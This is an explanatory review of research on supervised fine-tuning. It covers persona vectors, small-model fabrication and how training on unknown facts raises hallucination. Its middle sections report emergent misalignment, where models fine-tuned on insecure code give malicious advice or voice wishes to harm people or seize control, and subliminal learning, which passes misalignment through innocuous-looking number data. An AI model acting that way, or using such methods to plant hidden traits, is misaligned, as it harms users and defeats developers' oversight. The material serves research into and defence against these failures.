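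Part of the axis seems to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis taken from the tuned versions. The steered models completed "My job is to" more often as therapists or consultants and less often with a religious purpose. In the base models, the direction already represented helpful people, and it apparently became associated with being an AI later. When the researchers fed the tuned Gemma's role-playing replies to its base model, they found nearly the same main directions as in the tuned model. This shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but not that it would play them. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion, which researchers could detect as accurately in base models' activations as in those of instruction-tuned models.

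These comparisons don't separate SFT from later training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, separated the two using the published intermediate versions of Olmo 3 7B. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), they had the model write text with the trait and text with its opposite, and used the difference between the average activations as the trait's vector. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from the base model could still steer the finished chat model.

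Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied the base model's vectors after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened the effect of the impolite vector, as we might expect from polite demonstrations, but strengthened the effects of the other three. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only after DPO. The researchers suspect that the evil vector's effect grew because the trait is easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that explanation is puzzling because the vectors came from the base model. The test measures how far someone can steer the model, not how it behaves without steering. Still, it suggests that SFT made this model polite without making it harder to steer towards worse characters.

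### What insecure code teaches

If demonstrations are evidence about a character, training on one kind of bad behaviour could lead to other kinds. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was already a trained chat model, to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

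The figure usually quoted is 20% of answers, but this comes from eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in control models trained on secure code, or in those trained on insecure code when the prompts gave a harmless educational reason for it. So flawed code alone was not enough to produce the effect, and the request that came before it also mattered.

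The persona selection model has a neat explanation. In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues think is somewhat too strong, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. The model starts with a probability for each character c that might be speaking, and a prompt x with a reply y changes it:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) P(y | x, c)

Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being a careful programmer, whose programs contain a security flaw 2% of the time, and 1% to it being a malicious one, whose programs contain a flaw 80% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of the malicious programmer rises to 29%, and after two it reaches 94%. A malicious programmer is also likely to give malicious advice. If the user requested flawed code for a class, both programmers would supply it, so the example would hardly change the probabilities.

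Developers can use this to prevent the effect by rewriting the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which such rewriting reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, although suitable prompts could still bring much of it back.

Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature inside GPT-4o that became more active after this kind of training and could strengthen or suppress the misaligned behaviour. In pre-training text, the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as unsettled. Some researchers emphasise such personas, others the intent that the data implies, and others the training process itself. One proposal about the training process is that behaving badly in general is a simpler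 and more stable way to fit the data than behaving badly only when writing code.

### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the GPT-4o experiment and then tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on secure code, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

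Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others, including two base models, did so in one run, so there is only weak evidence that SFT on insecure code misaligns models with no previous chat training.

A small model that shows no emergent misalignment after training on one dataset may still show it after training on another. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results by Chua and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter version was between 0% and 9% on the medical data.

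Misalignment also appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the researchers could detect it, so the researchers recommend stopping early. This doesn't always remove the problem. They treated a stopping point as safe when they found no statistically significant difference, but with adversarial prompts the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

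A normal SFT mixture is also far more varied than 5,400 examples of the same fault. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that experiments should mix in ordinary examples. It also notes that bad data can look harmless. Marks and colleagues mention a model that, after training on outdated bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states.

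### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes picks cats.

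Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the journal version of this work, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers discarded any reply containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training on the remaining replies could still make a student misaligned.

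The teacher and student must share a base model, so the numbers can't simply encode the trait in a way that any model could learn. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two later findings that help explain this. The transfer depends mostly on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would produce different outputs, and it largely disappears when the loss mask excludes those tokens. The teacher's prompt also has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector during training. SFT makes the demonstrated numbers more likely by changing parameters that the student also uses to talk about animals. If both models started from the same parameters, a change that reproduces the teacher's slight bias in numbers can also reproduce its preference for cats.

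The students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). But the effect may depend on how developers fine-tune. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to the low-rank adapters that many of these experiments use. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check this explanation there because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method.

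Most of these students were already chat models. The risk in ordinary SFT is limited because the teacher and student must share a base model. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote many of Olmo 3's demonstrations, but the two have different base models, so Olmo 3 should not have picked up hidden traits this way. The risk is greater when developers train a model on its own earlier outputs.

### Where the parameters change

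*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained further only by SFT. It used four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, because most other model families release only chat models that have had training beyond SFT.

The two versions differed most near the output. In the largest OLMo 2, the similarity score for their activations (1 means the same structure) stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the end. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the parameters they measured changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

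They then swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions. In one test on the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the last fifth of the layers lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to establish much, and MMLU mainly tests knowledge, which we wouldn't expect SFT to affect most.

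A more useful experiment trained LoRA adapters in only some of the layers, keeping the number of trainable parameters about the same. This kind of test is needed to follow up the link that Harada and colleagues found between middle-layer changes and gains in accuracy. On school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 37.5% with adapters in only the second fifth of its layers, counting from the input, and 28% with adapters in all of them. In the two larger models, adapting the best middle section also beat adapting every layer by about three points. The smallest model scored 13.5% with adapters in only the last fifth of its layers and 19% with adapters in all of them.

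These results support training the middle layers, but the researchers compared several arrangements and highlighted the best. Also, the 32-billion-parameter model's best score was only 32%, lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's, so the training may not have brought out what the larger model could do.

The largest changes do not necessarily matter most. A large change in the last layers, close to the choice of tokens, may affect little more than wording. Changing only the output layer of Llama 2 recovered just over half of the chat model's gain in mathematics, so a good deal of the gain depends on changes in earlier layers. Later layers can also amplify a small change in a middle layer, so the last layer's activations could change a lot even if training had not changed its parameters.

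Some measures also exaggerate how much more the final layers change than the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers of the largest model and by more than 12 near the end. But activations are generally much larger in the final layers, so the same proportional change would look bigger there.

### Similar activations, different features

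Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked at activations more closely with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and can often describe what one responds to, such as Python code or legal disclaimers.

Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusals and tool calls. The starting point was the instruction-tuned version, although the paper calls it a base model, so the results concern further SFT and not the first step from base model to assistant. Activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in all three layers examined, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity of their features was much lower. After 2,000 logical inference examples,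 it was 0.87 in layer 7 and 0.56 in layer 22 of the model's 26 layers.

A small example shows how both can be true. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because they share a large first component. Removing that component leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of zero. Similarly, the autoencoder subtracts a fixed vector and then sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight change can switch a feature off completely.

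SFT can change which of a model's features are active without replacing its concepts. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on base models usually work well on the tuned versions, and that in one comparison fewer than 1% of features were specific to the tuned model.

Chopra also tried to identify the features that training disturbed. After logical inference training, which contained no programming, 40% of the features listed for layer 22 were related to code, but that is only four features out of ten. Chopra's other main claim is that safety training mostly affects early layers, citing 30 disturbed features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method listed ten features for each direction of change it flagged as unusual, and it flagged three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The totals therefore reflect the number of flagged directions and don't measure how many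 features changed in either layer.

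## What small chat models get wrong

A model can sound like a knowledgeable assistant without having the knowledge. This mismatch is greatest in small models, defined here as those with up to about 10 billion parameters. They invent names, dates and references, accept false premises, make mistakes in arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, contradict texts that the user supplies, and lose track of the conversation. Some of these errors come from the models' size, and others from their fine-tuning or the sampling method.

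### A faulty reply, marked

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published a reply from a model fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT. The question was how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE. Both are methods of reinforcement learning, and in both a policy, also called the actor, chooses the actions. Standard REINFORCE judges an action by the rewards that followed it, which is a noisy measure. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which learns to estimate how much reward to expect, and this reduces the noise. The imitation model listed four differences, all of them wrong:

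| Claim in the reply | Error |
|---|---|
| Actor-critic uses one critic, and REINFORCE uses one for each action | Standard REINFORCE has no critic |
| Actor-critic uses one actor, and REINFORCE uses one for each action | Both use a single policy for all actions |
| Actor-critic learns the policy and the actor together, and REINFORCE learns them separately | The policy and the actor are the same thing |
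| Actor-critic picks actions using an optimistic estimate of value, and REINFORCE uses the critic's estimate | Actor-critic doesn't require an optimistic estimate, and REINFORCE still has no critic |

The reply leaves out noise, the main point. But like ChatGPT's mostly correct answer, it opens with an overview, lists the differences and ends with a summary. A reader new to the subject could catch only the third error, because "actor" and "policy" mean the same thing in the reply's first sentence.

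### The imitation study

In 2023 the developers of Vicuna and similar models reported that SFT on ChatGPT's replies had made their models nearly as good as ChatGPT. To test this, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They drew their demonstrations from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers, and varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

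The imitation models looked good at first, staying on task where the base models often failed to follow instructions. About 70 crowd workers compared their replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers had left out programming and non-English prompts because the workers couldn't check them reliably.

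The results were different on tests with right answers, which were MMLU, Natural Questions (a set of short factual questions) and a programming test. Fine-tuning on the broad mixture did not improve on the base model's score in any of them, and sometimes lowered it, no matter how much data the researchers added. Starting from a larger base model did raise the scores.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the models came much closer to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format, because an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected short answer. For the same reason, some of the losses after conversational training may come from wordier answers rather than forgotten facts.

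The crowd workers missed the errors because SFT teaches the signs of a good answer, such as clear structure and a confident tone, much faster than it could teach the subject. These signs still reveal little about whether a small model is right. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) studied 3,019 short answers that Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, had given with high stated confidence. Of these, 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using 15 visible features, including length, readability and hedging. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier ranked the right one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For three other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the figure was between 54% and 64%.

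Better data and teachers have since overturned part of the 2023 conclusion. SFT on reasoning from stronger models now produces large gains in mathematics, as it did in the Rufus-Air recipe. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but their factual recall has hardly improved. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 about facts of varying obscurity. For models of a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA, which depends more on reasoning, the scores that developers reported for 30 models rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. These comparisons cover the models' whole training, so they can't show what SFT alone contributed.

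### A budget for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model can store by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a working city determined by the employer. Because the researchers knew how many possibilities there were, they could calculate how much information a model must have stored to recall the facts as well as it did.

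Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. Each biography had one of 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0). The person's pronoun adds one bit, and knowing which of 160 million possible names belong to people in the data adds about three bits per person. A whole biography takes about 51 bits.

With enough training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. A model with one billion parameters would then have a budget of 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, which is enough for about 39 million of these biographies. That assumes the model meets each fact 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording. Applying the paper's other results to a model of the same size gives much smaller budgets:

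| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Budget (megabytes) | Biographies (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 250 | 39 |
| The same, with parameters then compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 88 | 13 |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 125 | 19 |
| 100 exposures, with seven tokens of junk for each useful one | 0.05 | 6 | 0.9 |

The second row matters for small models because people often compress them to run on phones and laptops. Compressing to 8 bits per parameter caused no loss. The last row is probably the most like ordinary pre-training on an obscure subject, though putting a marker similar to a website's name before the useful text reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

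These budgets are for models that learn only biographies. A chat model also needs its parameters for grammar, programming and everything else it learns, but real facts can take fewer bits than random ones because they are often partly guessable. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data and got a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the budget for a one-billion-parameter model to 450 megabytes. Researchers haven't settled on one figure, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites both. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could in principle hold all of it, while a one-billion-parameter model could hold only 2 billion bits.

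*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested real models and also found that larger ones had stored more facts. The researchers gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as not stored if the model usually failed at both. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98%, but without reasoning first they failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts when asked in different ways. So a large model's factual error is often a failure of recall, while a small model is more likely to lack the fact.

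### Rare facts and invented references

Small models lose some facts more than others. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. They then searched for each reference using a verification service that one of them co-founded. The service agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never rated a fabricated reference as real.

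The service could verify only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. The model gave nine references on political science, eight of them to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for its first authors, and a Smith appeared in all 24 topics. These models had learned the format of a reference and filled it in with common names. Within the Llama family, the service fully verified 30% of references from the model with 8 billion parameters, 63% from the one with 70 billion and 72% from the one with 405 billion.

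Across 16 models, Smith and colleagues fitted the quality of the references to a curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A topic with a tenth as many works lowers the predicted quality about as much as halving the model's size. The two variables explain 60% of the variation, so training data and methods matter too. Among the real papers that the models recalled, the median number of citations was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. The small model knew mainly the famous ones.

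Chat models are especially prone to inventing dates. In Li's tests, models of all sizes got 37% to 47% of questions about founding years wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of questions about capital cities. Many four-digit numbers look like plausible years. A well-known bridge also appears in many texts that never mention when it opened, so a model can learn about the bridge without learning its opening date.

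Small models lose rare material first partly because they have limited storage space, but also because training on common material overwrites it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of rare and common artificial tasks that even the small models could learn. A small model improved briefly after training on a rare task, then lost the improvement as training on the common tasks changed the same parameters. A larger model had room to learn the common tasks well, after which they stopped overwriting the rare ones, because text that a model already predicts well produces only small updates. The researchers found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the pre-training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

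### Arithmetic and multi-step slips

Arithmetic errors can look just as plausible as invented references. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters on 16,991 multiplication problems, with no room for working. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B scored 56%, and its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was off by an even number 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. For example, 47 × 86 is 4,042, and an error of this kind would be 4,062, which has the right length and the right first and last digits.

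The models always output their most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these errors. Size doesn't fully explain them either, because the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 outscored the 2-billion-parameter version.

Writing out the steps helps a model, but it can make a mistake at any step. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a model that set out eight measurements correctly but added them up to 32 inches instead of 28. In other solutions, a model counted an item twice or misread the units of an intermediate result. Once a model has written a wrong number, it continues as if the number were right.

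### Losing the thread

A conversation gives a model more chances to build on a mistake. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks normally given in a single message and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The correct answer is 5 hours. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then will say 3 hours and have to revise its answer.

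ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named the paper one of its outstanding papers and noted how poorly training data matches the way people use the models. All 15 models that the researchers tested did worse when the information came in pieces. These are average scores for the smallest and for one of the strongest:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, one message | Llama 3.1 8B, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
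|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 63.9 | 37.4 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Database queries | 64.1 | 25.9 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 82.9 | 45.5 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Python functions | 27.4 | 21.7 | 97.4 | 68.1 |

Over all six tasks, the small model kept 62.5% of its single-message performance when requests were split across several turns, and the large one kept 64.5%, so size made almost no difference. The large model did handle rewording better. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list, the small model, Llama, still fell to 47.7 on database queries and 21.2 on Python functions. Its whole loss on Python functions may therefore come from the new wording rather than the extra turns.

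The models tended to answer too early, guess missing details and stick to their earlier answers. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. Performance in the best runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. With a single message, setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling, cut this gap for GPT-4o-mini from 16 points to 7. In conversations, though, the gap stayed at about 50 points, and it was still around 30 when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

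Researchers disagree about why models get lost in multi-turn conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models misread what the user wants, not that they lack the ability to do the task. Training is at least part of the cause, because further training helps. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for holding back when it can't yet answer, which raised the score on the multi-turn tests from 62.6% to 75.1%.

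### What sampling adds

Because replies are sampled, a model can get a fact wrong even when it has stored it. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reports on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that repeatedly answered prompts they could sometimes get right. Depending on the model, 66% to 88% of the answers were wrong. These rates exclude prompts with too few right or too few wrong answers to analyse, so they don't apply to questions that a model reliably gets right.

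Always choosing the most probable token (a temperature of zero) makes a model more consistent, but if the model favors a wrong answer, it will give that answer every time. Smith and colleagues used a temperature of zero for all the references described above. When Pandey and colleagues raised the temperature of three small models from zero to 0.7, the rates of confident error changed by at most 3.5 percentage points.

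Asking a model the same question several times can also expose errors, because a model that lacks a fact often invents a different answer each time. In a small test, Pandey and colleagues sampled Apple's model five times per question and withheld the answer when the responses differed too much. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of all the questions.

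### False premises and supplied texts

Models of the same size can differ greatly in how they handle a question with no correct answer. Pandey and colleagues asked four models 110 questions with false premises, such as asking for a property of something that doesn't exist, and counted answers given with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. They also had the models summarise 310 texts, including emails and news articles, while a model judge checked whether each summary stayed faithful to its source:

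| Model | False premises answered confidently (%) | Harmless texts refused (%) | Faithful summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model, about 3B | 69.1 | 18.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4 | 0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7 | 0 | 74.3 |
| Ministral 3B | 7.3 | 0 | 68.1 |

Size can't explain a tenfold difference among models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is the most likely cause, although Apple's model also ran on different software from the others, and a model that expresses lower confidence would look better on this measure. Models that accepted false premises more often also wrote more faithful summaries. A tendency to treat everything in the prompt as true would produce both results, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

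Size still matters when very small models work from a supplied text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports much higher rates of unsupported statements for Qwen3-0.6B than for four models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, in all four languages tested. Among the larger models, more parameters did not always mean fewer errors.

Asking a small model to check a question's premise before answering may not help. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with false premises. Qwen2.5-3B labeled nearly every question sound, and its scores separated sound questions from unsound ones slightly worse than chance. Four other models did only modestly better.

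*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests models on programming requests that they should decline. Models with up to 7 billion parameters made up an answer to 84% of the requests that were impossible in theory, compared with 32% for the largest models. But when a request named a software package that sounded real but didn't exist, the largest models still answered as if it existed 85% of the time.

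## Why fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts causes fabrication

Suppose a demonstration asks who founded a minor religious movement and gives the founder's name. A model that learned the name in pre-training practices answering from memory. A small model may never have learned it, but SFT still makes the name more probable. After thousands of such examples, the model may learn to produce a name whenever someone asks for one, even when it has none to recall.

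Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, credit this conjecture to several people, including John Schulman, who gave a talk on the subject in 2023 while at OpenAI. If it is right, even accurate example replies can teach a model to fabricate when their writers knew facts that the model doesn't. The same dataset could therefore be harmless for a large model and harmful for a small one. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, similarly argue that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess instead of admitting ignorance.

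### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To test the conjecture, Gekhman and colleagues had to find out which facts a model already had. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and a collection of short questions made from the Wikidata database. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. The resulting 170 answers put each question into one of four groups:

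| Group | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
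| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The model might still produce an "unknown" fact if it gave more than 170 answers, but the label seems to be mostly right. The model answered no more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, whatever the researchers fine-tuned it on.

"Hallucination" has a narrow meaning in this research. The test questions covered different facts from the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on what it learned in pre-training. Gekhman and colleagues therefore treated a fall in test accuracy as hallucination about things the model already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later defined hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. A fall in accuracy on known facts can't measure a different kind of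 failure, in which a model invents a fact it never knew.

### Errors rise as the model learns the new facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model for up to 50 epochs on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to accuracy.

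The unknown examples lowered test accuracy when training ran longer. By 50 epochs the model had learned everything in its training data, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the lower its accuracy was. With half the examples unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. With all of them unknown, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Long training on known facts alone barely reduced accuracy, so the number of epochs can't explain the drop by itself.

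The researchers fitted a straight-line formula to the results after each epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the whole dataset made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% accuracy if the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% if it has learned both halves. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

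The harm also extended to seven kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there, at −3.0. Fine-tuning on the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore make the model worse at identifying a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its existing knowledge. They tested only one model, because sorting the facts alone required generating more than 15 million answers.

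### Copied behaviour, limited capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 highly known facts, with or without 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on highly known facts held out of training. The model got 95.8% of these right after training on known facts only, and 78.0% after training on both. In the mixed run, accuracy first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell as it learned the unknown facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points lower when trained on both kinds of facts than when trained on known facts only.

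The researchers compared three explanations, which make different predictions:

- *Copied behaviour* is Schulman's argument. SFT rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. Any unknown facts should then do about the same harm.
- *Limited capacity* means that new facts push out old ones because the model has run out of room. The harm should depend on how many new facts there are, whatever they are about.
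- *Interference* means that learning a fact about one thing changes what the model has stored about similar things. The harm should depend on how much the new names resemble the old ones.

To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions, the countries and the training method were the same for both.

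After the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on held-out real places was 39 points below its peak. The drop was at most 4 points when the facts were about random identifiers, even though the model learned them just as completely. Giving the places invented countries instead of real ones hardly changed either result.

The researchers also made names of intermediate likeness by replacing one or two tokens of a lifelike name with pieces of random identifiers. These are the results for 10,000 new facts, with the cosine similarity between each kind of name and real cities in the last layer of the base model:

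| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Lifelike, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Lifelike, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Lifelike | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A lack of capacity can't explain this. If each answer is one of about 200 countries, the answers to a million questions contain about 8 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can store about 3 billion bits. Even if it were already full, it would have to overwrite only a small part of what it had stored.

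The results also count against the simplest version of the copied-behaviour explanation, in which learning unknown facts makes a model answer carelessly in general. If that were so, random identifiers should have done as much harm as lifelike names. But all the random identifiers begin with "Loc_", so the model could have learned to guess about those and still answer questions about Milan as before. A habit that spreads to similar-looking questions would also produce the graded results in the table. The experiment rules out a habit of careless answering that affects all questions equally, but Schulman's argument does not depend on such a general habit.

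### How one fact disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simple model of memory. Represent each subject by a list of numbers, its key k, and each possible answer by another list, u. A matrix W stores the facts, and the score of an answer for a subject is uᵀWk. A training step on a new subject j with answer a then changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

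η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets are dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, and if it is zero, training on the new fact does not affect the old one.

Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece by 1 for Bergadena. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, the score of Greece for Milan rises by 0.7. If Italy leads by 5 for Milan, about seven such increases would make the model place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take about 50. In practice, the new facts raise the scores of many different countries, so their effects partly cancel out. In the researchers' analysis, the risk of forgetting an old fact therefore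 depends on a sum S, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one.

This puts the four kinds of name in the right order, but it doesn't correctly predict how much forgetting each causes. If we use the similarities in the table as overlaps, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 200,000, while ten thousand lifelike names give at most 10,000, since no overlap exceeds 1. The formula would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused much less. This doesn't refute Kaplan and colleagues' account, which they claim predicts only the order, but it does mean that either last-layer similarity is a poor measure of overlap or the memory model is too simple.

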